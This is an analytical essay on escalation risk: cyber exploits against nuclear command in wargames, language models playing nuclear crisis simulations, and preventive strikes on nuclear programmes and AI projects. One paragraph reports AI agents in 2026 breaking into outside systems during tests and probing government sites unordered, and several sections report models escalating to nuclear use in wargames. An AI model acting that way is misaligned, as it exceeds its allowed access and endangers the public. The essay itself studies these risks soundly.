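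Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested the two explanations on the American public in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). Their survey experiments described an attack on the United States and varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyber attack, even when they thought it had done about as much harm as the other kinds. So the small damage done by most hacking can't be the whole reason for restraint, and a government might hold back even after losing something as valuable as a training site. This is only moderately reassuring, because a survey records what members of the public think after reading a short text, while a president would be listening to advisers who might believe the country had just lost the race to superintelligence.

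### Holding an exploit against an enemy's nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, then studied an attack on a more dangerous target, the systems leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear use. Over about two years, 115 teams with 580 players in all played the same crisis at the Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford, Sandia National Laboratories and several other places, including in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 70% of the players were American. Some 16% described themselves as nuclear experts and 15% as cyber experts.

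Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. An equally strong neighbour wanted one of the state's border regions. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising there and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams chose from sixteen kinds of action and explained their plans in writing. No opponent responded to their moves, and what a team did in the first scenario had no effect on the second.

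The researchers varied only what each team knew about cyber weapons. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither.

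The teams behaved quite differently from what much of the scholarship implied, which was that the vulnerable teams would be the most dangerous. Acton argued in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that fear of cyber operations against a state's nuclear forces could pressure it to use the weapons before losing them, regardless of how well the operations worked in practice.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the uprising | Used its exploit in the invasion | Used nuclear weapons in the invasion |
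|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons over the uprising. In the invasion, 9% of teams did, and all of them held an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, that is roughly nine teams. Half of the teams in the invasion would have held an exploit, so the chance that all nine did by luck is about (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%. The difference between 21% and 11% is only about three teams, so it could easily be luck.

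Vulnerable players mostly became more careful, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Among players with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% said after the first scenario that the vulnerability made nuclear restraint more likely, and 48% said so after the second. No team's written plan gave fear of a vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

The exploit encouraged aggression because it seemed to offer a chance to disarm the neighbour. In the invasion, 43 teams wrote about trying to do this. Twenty planned to use a cyber attack on nuclear command, nineteen planned to combine one with attacks by other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned to do it without a cyber attack. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, two scholars of cyber conflict, had similarly predicted that a state with an exploit would be under pressure to use it and to attack with its other forces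 quickly, because the exploit might stop working at any time.

Players also trusted the exploit more than they should have. The researchers had described it in almost the same words as the vulnerability, with the same uncertainties, but players believed in their own weapon and thought they could repair their own weakness. In the invasion, more than 30% of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players considered a cyber attack on nuclear command less escalatory than other options, since the neighbour might not find out who was responsible. (A government that lost contact with its missiles in the middle of a war would probably not need long to decide whom to blame.)

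Vulnerability did create a different danger, because some teams let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on the command system. Under that order, a computer fault that looked like sabotage could start a nuclear war without any decision by the head of state.

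The exploit in the game was much better than any that a real government is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues made it so powerful because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely affect behaviour. If even this exploit had no effect, they could be confident that weaker ones wouldn't either. It did have an effect, so the game doesn't show how much a more realistic exploit would matter. The game was also limited because it had no opponent, so no team had to deal with what its neighbour did next.

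A state with an exploit against a rival's training site would be less confident than one with an exploit against the rival's nuclear command, because wrecking the site would leave all the rival's missiles ready to fire. The finding applies more directly to advanced AI that might find ways into a rival's nuclear command system. A state with such an AI would be in the same position as the exploit-only teams, and its rival would know that.

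Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the effect of a cyber operation on nuclear risk depends on the structure of the network it attacks. Concentrating information and command in a few places makes a network more efficient, but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complexity and entanglement make inadvertent escalation more likely. By this argument, a single large data centre that processed missile warnings for a whole country could increase the risk of both kinds of escalation.

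### Why cyber attacks rarely escalate, and whether that would hold in a crisis

Borghard and Lonergan explain the record by arguing that cyber weapons are poor tools for retaliation. If Blue wants to answer the attack on its training site with a cyber attack on a similar target in Red, it can need months or years to prepare access, and the effect will often be small. Using that access may also show Red how Blue got in, so that Blue loses a source of intelligence or a weapon it wanted to save for a real war. Blue could use missiles instead, but Borghard and Lonergan think a government would do so only in rare circumstances, because cyber attacks seldom do enough harm to seem to justify it.

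The destruction of a country's main training site might be one of those rare circumstances. The rest of the argument would still apply, but it implies that if Blue's leaders feel they must respond and cannot do so with a cyber attack, they are more likely to use missiles.

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis accept that cyber conflict has been fairly calm but doubt that it would stay that way. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they argue that its effect depends on how tense relations are between the rivals. In quiet times, cyber operations relieve pressure because they let governments hurt or spy on each other without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, when both sides expect war, the same operations could help to start it. Each side has a reason to use its access to the other's networks before losing it, and may interpret an intrusion as the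 start of an attack when it would have ignored the same intrusion a year earlier.

An article in War on the Rocks on the same dispute says sceptics have accurately explained why cyber conflict has not yet turned into conventional war. It compares the conditions that restrain escalation to a stable car with new tyres, which keeps even a novice driver out of trouble. However, the record of restraint comes mostly from periods without a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, points out that the lack of correlation between rivals' cyber operations and later crises is not evidence about operations carried out once a crisis has begun.

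There are almost no real cases of cyber operations in crises between nuclear-armed states. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written under the Biden administration, notes that there had been none in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and warns policymakers not to count on cyber operations to calm one. India and Pakistan have since used them in the fighting of May 2025, but it is hard to tell from the public record whether they made any difference.

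Schneider's wargames give some support to both sides of this argument. Even in the invasion, with nuclear forces mobilised, nine teams in ten did not use nuclear weapons. But teams were far more willing to attack nuclear command in the invasion than during the uprising, when fewer than half of the exploit-only teams did so. Fear that the enemy might do the same deterred some teams during the uprising, but had almost no deterrent effect once the stakes rose. This is close to what Healey and Jervis would expect.

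A government in a crisis also has to work out what an intrusion is for and who carried it out. Acton describes three ways it could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces. It might mistake spying for an attack. Malicious software might spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Or the government might blame its main rival for a third party's intrusion.

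AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are now also possible third parties. In 2026, some got into outside computer systems during tests and training, and some probed government sites, although no state had ordered them to. In September, the United States and China announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Blue could use it to tell Red that a runaway agent had caused an intrusion, but Red would still have to decide whether to believe Blue, since a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same thing.

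### Language models in command

Researchers use language models in wargames partly because human players are slow and expensive, while a model can play the same crisis hundreds of times. They also want to know how models behave in a nuclear crisis because armed forces have begun to use them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model might still influence a leader through the assessments and options it supplies.

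The two best-known early studies appeared in 2024, and the models they used are now several generations old. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let models run invented nations in three scenarios, one of which began with a cyber attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. Telling a model that the people it was simulating were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

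*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of models playing against each other. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

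In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number for scoring, but the models saw only the descriptions. When a model chose a nuclear option, even just a threat, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would push the action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

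Payne counts nuclear use in 95% of the games and strategic nuclear threats, such as a threat to destroy cities, in 76%.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

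(The percentages are shares of the games each model played. The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

The 95% figure is probably a little too high as a measure of actual nuclear use. It counts any choice at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher rungs, "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Final Nuclear Warning", are only threats. According to Payne, on three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

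All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower rung and an accident escalated that choice to all-out war.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In the nine games without one, it rarely went beyond nuclear signalling, and it lost every game against another model. In the twelve games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached the rung for limited nuclear use or higher in every game it played. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, but an accident turned them into an attack on cities. With a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest choice in each game rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to a level between a threat against cities and a final warning.

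Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of decisions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear use, which has held among human leaders since 1945, did not restrain the models. He suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or may have learned from Cold War writings that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

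### How much the rules and prompts explain

A simpler explanation is that Payne's rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost ground immediately unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but victory did not depend on how many people died. If one side chose all-out nuclear war and the other didn't, the game did not count this as a disaster for both. A threat against cities also gained little territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave each side a reason to use one. The models did not see the scoring numbers, but they saw the result of every turn.

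The scenario descriptions also encouraged nuclear use, so a model that used nuclear weapons in these games was more or less following its briefing. In one scenario with a deadline, both models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they were told that defeat would end their nation's independence and that they had to consider all options.

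This makes the deadline result hard to interpret. The games with deadlines used different stories from those without, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. One deadline story is useful here because it mentioned neither a nuclear attack nor the end of the regime. Two states were competing for minerals essential to advanced technology, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would win all of them, along with technological leadership for a generation. GPT-5.2 played this scenario twice against other models and reached the rung for limited nuclear use or higher both times. The scenario is the closest of Payne's to a dispute over AI infrastructure, and the results suggest that a winner-takes-all deadline can affect escalation even when the story doesn't mention a nuclear attack. But there were only two games, and the rules still rewarded the higher rung.

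Payne answers the charge of priming by pointing out that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, so the rules did not make nuclear use inevitable. This is a fair answer about the differences between the models, but it doesn't justify the 95% figure, which would very likely have been lower if the score had counted a ruined city as a loss.

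In a study published in August 2026, Jensen and colleagues from CSIS and the company Scale AI tested eight models from American and Chinese developers. The models had no opponent and no score. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

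Each model chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of its answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often (58%). Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. For three of them, the share also rose when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

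Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from what each study counts. Payne reports the share of games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon, and his two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be about 47% (1 − 0.98³¹), even though each model would rarely choose it in a single answer. For one model alone, making about 16 decisions, the chance would be about 28%. The rest of the gap must come from the rules, the prompts, the choice of models, and the fact that Payne's models were reacting to each other.

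The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. A general who consulted the same model twice about the same crisis might well get different advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. This is a good reason not to assume that a model has a single fixed attitude to nuclear weapons.

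### What the games can be trusted on

Wargames can hold players' attention, but it is very hard to make players as afraid as they would be in a real crisis. Schneider and colleagues argue that a wargame absorbs people more than a survey does, and they have some evidence. When they gave both groups the same scenario, 97.5% of wargame players answered questions about it correctly, against 73% of survey respondents. Schelling, who also worked with wargames, recalled that participants came to see the game as real, or as something that could be. Nobody knows which way the lack of fear biases the results. It might make players bolder, since they lose nothing, although many of Schneider's players were anxious to avoid nuclear use even in a game. One reported that their team had "overruled and impeached" its head of state for wanting to use the arsenal.

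The designers' choices affect the results at least as much. In the fifteen CSIS and MIT games, the organisers approved every request to use nuclear weapons, and the weapons destroyed targets in eight games. About 9% of Schneider's teams used them in a single decision with no reply from the enemy, and Payne counts their use in 95% of games that rewarded the higher rung. These figures measure different things, and none estimates how often a real crisis would go nuclear. Game designers know that their choices can mislead. The Atlantic Council discusses "Wargame Pathologies", a 2004 report by wargaming experts on the ways games fail.

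Organisers seldom repeat a wargame with the same scenario and starting conditions, so they usually can't tell whether a surprising result had a cause or was chance. Schneider's use of 115 teams largely solves that problem. Researchers can test language models often enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the 380,000 answers came from only eight models. Asking the same model again gives a more exact picture of that model, but no new information about how a president would behave. The results also go out of date quickly. Newer versions have already replaced Payne's three models, as he expected.

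None of these experiments tested the arrangement governments are most likely to use, in which a human leader decides after reading a model's analysis. The leader might ignore a reckless recommendation or trust it too much, as Schneider's players trusted their exploit. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames to observe how people and machines behave together under pressure.

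The most serious problem with these wargames is that their results can't be checked against a real case. The only nuclear attacks in war, in August 1945, hit a country without nuclear weapons, and no crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear use. Payne points out that this makes even the human taboo against nuclear use hard to judge, since it may have survived only because no crisis put enough pressure on it.

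Comparisons within a single experiment are less affected by this than overall rates are. Nuclear use may have been too common or too rare in Schneider and colleagues' game, but every team faced the same invasion. Their finding that an exploit made teams more aggressive and a vulnerability did not could still be right even if the true rate of nuclear use were a hundred times lower.

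## Preventive strikes, from nuclear programmes to AI projects

In Schneider's wargame, teams attacked their neighbour's nuclear command during an invasion. A government might also attack in peacetime because it expects a rival to become too strong to resist later. Strategists call this a preventive attack, and reserve "pre-emptive" for striking first when an enemy seems about to attack. A rival's AI project could prompt a preventive attack, but no government is known to have bombed an AI project for this reason, so most of the evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

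### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments with similar expectations of how a war would end can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new power. Even if it sincerely offers generous terms today, nobody can enforce them later.

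Suppose that a declining state and a rising rival are in dispute over something worth 1 per period, say per year. The declining state weighs each later period by *d*, so if *d* = 0.9, next year's benefits count for 90% of this year's. If it fights now, it wins the whole stake for good with probability *p*. The war costs it *c* in every period, because the damage lasts. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* per period, or (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. If the state waits, the most its rival can give it is the whole stake for this period, which is worth 1. After that the rival has pulled ahead and takes everything. The declining state attacks if

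(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1

*p* − *c* > 1 − *d*.

If *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9, it attacks whenever *c* is below 0.4. In that case, the rival cannot prevent the war even by conceding everything it can today.

The risk of nuclear retaliation raises *c*, the expected loss per period from war. Let *r* be the chance that the rival retaliates with nuclear weapons, and let the loss per period be 0.1 from ordinary fighting and 100, a hundred times the stake, from nuclear war. Then *c* = 0.1 + 100*r*, and the state attacks only if *r* is below 0.003, or 0.3%. Like Ellsberg's critical risk, this threshold is the largest chance of disaster that a government should accept, but here the government accepts the risk to avoid a loss that hasn't happened yet.

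Whether a declining state attacks also depends on the timing of its decline. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when a large shift in power happens quickly. If power shifts slowly, the rival can make enough concessions during the shift to keep the peace. Suppose the declining state expects to keep the whole stake for five periods before losing it. Waiting is then worth about 4.1, while fighting is worth at most 4, even if nuclear retaliation is impossible. The state has no reason to attack yet, but it may have one as the loss gets closer.

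So far, the worst that can happen to a state that waits is that it loses the stake. Its leaders may fear something worse, such as conquest or the death of much of the population. Let *L* be the loss per period, from the next period on, if the rival pulls ahead, and assume that a failed attack leaves the state facing the same loss. The condition for attacking becomes

*c* < *p* − (1 − *d*) + *pdL*.

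| Feared loss per period (*L*) | Highest acceptable nuclear risk if the attack has a 50% chance of success | Same, with a 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (loses only the stake) | 0.3% | Never attacks |
| 1 (as much again as the stake) | 0.75% | Never attacks |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| 100 (as bad as nuclear war) | 45.3% | 8.9% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe will happen if they fall behind. A government that expects to lose some trade and influence should hardly ever attack a nuclear-armed rival, but one that expects to be destroyed might take an enormous risk, even on an attack that will probably fail.

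The example also assumes that a successful attack stops the rival permanently, whereas most strikes on nuclear programmes have at best delayed them. With the same costs, a strike certain to delay the rival by one period gains 0.9, less than the total ordinary fighting costs of 1. A strike certain to delay the rival by three periods gains about 2.4, which makes it worthwhile only if the nuclear risk is below about 0.14%.

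### Attacks on nuclear programmes

| Case | Main motive | Delay achieved | Retaliation | Target's nuclear status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Fear that a bomb would embolden China in Asia | None; no attack | None | No weapons until October 1964 |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Pressure over the border, and fear of a growing arsenal | None; no attack | None; China prepared for war | Small arsenal |
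| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli fear of an Iraqi bomb | Disputed | None from Iraq at the time | No weapons |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli fear of a Syrian bomb | Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor | None | No weapons |
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | Slowing enrichment without a war | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years | Probably cyber attacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company | No weapons |
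| Iran, 2025–26 | Stopping an Iranian bomb | Months to two years by early American estimates; now unknown | Missiles at Israel and at American bases, and strikes on Gulf data centres | No weapons |

In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against China's nuclear programme, or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance very little, and that an attack would at best disable the known sites for a few years. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month. American analysts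 had expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used uranium, so an attack on the supposed plutonium plant would not have stopped it.

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them to Soviet cities. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, Moscow hinted that it might destroy China's nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react. The threat was partly meant to force Beijing into talks, and it seems to have worked, since the two prime ministers met in September and negotiations began in October. But it also frightened China's leaders so badly that they left Beijing and put their armed forces on high alert, and it made them more likely to mistake an ordinary military movement for the start of an attack.

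On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed the French-supplied Osirak reactor near Baghdad, destroying it before it began running. Iraq was busy with its war against Iran and did not hit back. The attack is the usual example of a successful preventive strike, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) to argue that it started a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Until then, Iraqi scientists had been slowly moving towards being able to build a bomb, without clear orders or enough money. Afterwards Saddam Hussein gave them both, and they began to enrich uranium at hidden sites. Enrichment was technically harder than making plutonium in a reactor, and the work was badly run, but by the Gulf War in 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

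Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq might have had a bomb by 1991 if Osirak had survived. That is possible, though French technicians and international inspectors would have made it difficult to divert plutonium unnoticed. The Iraqi sources establish fairly well that Saddam became more determined to build a bomb after the strike. But nobody knows what he would have done with the reactor, so nobody knows whether he ended up nearer to a bomb than he would have been without the strike.

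Syria responded differently when Israeli aircraft destroyed an almost finished reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. The case is weak evidence that a strike can end a programme permanently, because Syria fell into civil war in 2011 and had little chance to start again.

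Stuxnet is the nearest precedent for a covert cyber attack on an AI training site. The computer worm damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Investigators generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. The target was valuable and the damage was physical, but Iran did not go to war over it. However, Iran could replace the machines, and it went on to enrich more uranium than before.

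### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Over twelve days, Israeli and American forces destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, the IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

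Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that bomb-makers want. A year later, Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* that Iran had not told the agency what had happened to this uranium or the bombed sites. The Indian newspaper Metro Vaartha reports that the attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. By August the main sites were badly damaged, but experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs.

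The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended most of the inspections needed to measure the setback. In a confidential 2026 report, the IAEA called itself "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, according to the Associated Press article *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). A government that bombs a programme to feel safer may know much less about it afterwards, and that uncertainty gives it a reason to bomb again.

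As in Iraq after 1981, the attacks may have strengthened Iran's case for building a bomb, since its leaders can see that no one has bombed North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 reports that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, now considers it necessary to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So far this is only a threat, and Iran has long denied wanting a bomb.

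### Who attacks whom

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied this question statistically in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either when the other state was highly autocratic or had recently fought them, and when the two had very different foreign-policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that governments will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. This fits the table of acceptable risks above, in which the feared loss matters most.

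The study's limits matter as much as its findings when applying it to AI. It counts plans that leaders rejected as well as attacks they carried out, so it better explains why governments consider attacking than why they go ahead. It also excludes targets that already had nuclear weapons, which both the United States and China have.

None of the four targets that were attacked had nuclear weapons. In the one case where the target, China, did have them, the Soviet Union made threats and then negotiated. The commitment model predicts this pattern, since a nuclear arsenal makes an attack more dangerous for the attacker. But one case can't show that nuclear weapons caused the restraint, because Soviet leaders also had to consider a long land war with China and an unfriendly response from Washington.

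### RAND's framework for advanced AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. RAND, where Burdette and Demelash work, also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The study uses four variables, which Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

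The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. Governments have more reason to attack if they think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more still if they expect the change to be rapid and the leading state to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. The danger would be greater if an AI could improve itself and so change the military balance within months.

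The second is whether an attack would work, which depends on how AGI gets built. If it needs a few enormous data centres, an attacker has only a few targets to hit. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicated sites, so that losing any one of them can't stop the work.

The third is how much the attacker stands to lose by attacking. Between two nuclear powers, the main danger is escalation to a general war, which could cause the destruction the attacker was trying to avoid. Covert sabotage would probably be less dangerous for the attacker than a missile strike, but it might also achieve less.

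The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, even if it never goes to war. A government that expects a friendly state to overtake it may feel no need to bomb that state. Britain, for example, did not attack the United States when American power outgrew its own.

Burdette and Demelash looked at three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This reverses the usual assumption that the state losing the race is the one that attacks. A plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may think its new weapons would let it attack with few losses. A state that is behind has to decide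 whether to risk nuclear war over something that does not exist yet.

One historical case is a reason for caution about this conclusion. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some American officials and commentators argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but American leaders chose not to. They had few bombs at first, and a war would have meant fighting the Soviet army in Europe, so their restraint may be weak evidence of how a state would act if its monopoly let it win with few losses.

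Clark infers from the study that if belief in AGI makes attacks more likely, experts who convince governments of AGI's importance may also be making war more likely. He finds the reply that "keeping people in the dark is crazy" natural but incomplete. The study is about beliefs, so the danger could grow even if AGI proved disappointing.

### Formal models and games about an AI race

Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a gloomier result. It uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In the simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. The possibility of decisive "wonder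 weapons" and that of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse.

This contradicts Burdette and Demelash less than it seems to. A Prisoner's Dilemma ends in mutual harm because its payoffs are defined that way, so the important question is whether sabotage would benefit the saboteur. In the commitment model, that depends mostly on what a state expects to lose by waiting. If it would lose only the stake, an attack is worthwhile only when it has a fair chance of working and the nuclear risk is tiny. If it expects to be destroyed, an attack can be worthwhile at much worse odds. The United States and China have also had every opportunity to wreck each other's data centres, and neither is known to have done it.

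In Intelligence Rising, a game that simulates an AI race, players sometimes start a war. Teams represent AI companies and governments, including those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, quotes the developers' explanation that without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, those states could see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence.

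In these games the runner-up attacks, whereas Burdette and Demelash worry more about an attack by the leader. The difference may arise because players know from the game's premise that transformative AI is coming, so a team that is behind has no reason to wait and see whether the threat is real. A real government would have good reason to wait. The developers' conclusions also come from watching sessions without a comparison group, so they can't be used to estimate how often a government would attack.

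### Would falling behind be fatal?

Thirty years after his article on the commitment problem, Fearon wrote about AGI in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of essays that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He disputes the model's most important assumption, that a state loses everything once its rival pulls ahead. He argues that a state that can still destroy some of its enemy's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's drones or however large its economy.

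Fearon's example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea, and before it had nuclear weapons it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now it is quite secure against invasion. The United States has far more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim family give up its own. If such a large economic lead gives so little power over a small nuclear state, Fearon sees no reason why AGI would give one great power control over another.

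AGI could overturn this only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, move its forces at random, and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would face similar problems. Even if one worked, an enemy could smuggle nuclear devices into the country or deliver them by underwater drone.

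To add Fearon's point to the model, suppose that the declining state would keep a fraction *k* of the stake after its rival pulls ahead. Waiting is then worth 1 + 9*k*, while fighting is worth at most 4. If the state expects to keep a third of the stake or more, it should not attack, even with no danger of nuclear retaliation. The rival's nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war by making an attack dangerous, and the state's own weapons also discourage it by making falling behind less frightening.

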